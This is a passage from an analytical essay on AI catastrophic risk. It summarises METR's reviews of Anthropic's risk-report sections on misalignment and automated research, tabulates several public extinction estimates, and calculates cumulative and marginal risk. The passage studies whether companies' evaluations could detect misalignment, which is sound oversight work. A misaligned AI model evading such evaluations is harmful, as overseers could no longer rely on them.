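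Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They attributed much less of this to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

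This makes the rating fragile, because each more capable model weakens the main reason for it. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to the blog post on the August report, models already scored near the top on Anthropic's best tests of this ability. A company can't use such tests to tell whether a new model has crossed a threshold.

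### Estimates of extinction

Some of the people building these systems give much more alarming figures for the future. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported Coxon. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported Hubinger's estimate, and Axios set it beside others:

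| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | Human extinction | Next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | None |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | up to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

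These figures are hard to compare because time periods are missing. Hubinger's figure comes to about 1% a year, so it could describe a faster-growing danger than Hinton's, even though it looks lower.

Hubinger's estimate works out at about a million times Russell's more lenient limit and about 200 times the yearly rate implied by the superforecasters' estimate for this century. It is close to the 1% a year that Jones made up for his first model, in which a moderately cautious planner would stop using AI after four and a half years. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is a reason not to take the figure literally but doesn't show that the danger is small.

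Hubinger's estimate and Anthropic's "low" rating can both be right, because the estimate covers a decade of future systems while the rating covers only one summer's models. If the risk were 0.5% in each half-year, a company might call it low in every report, yet the total risk over twenty reports would be 9.5%. The risk is more likely to grow as systems improve than to stay constant, in which case early reports would be weak evidence of later risk.

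An overall estimate also doesn't show how much risk one company's decision adds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years if every company continues, and a 9% chance if one of them stops. That company adds one percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths. Even spread over ten years, the added risk is about 100,000 times Russell's yearly limit, though the company could call it marginal because most of the danger would remain without it.
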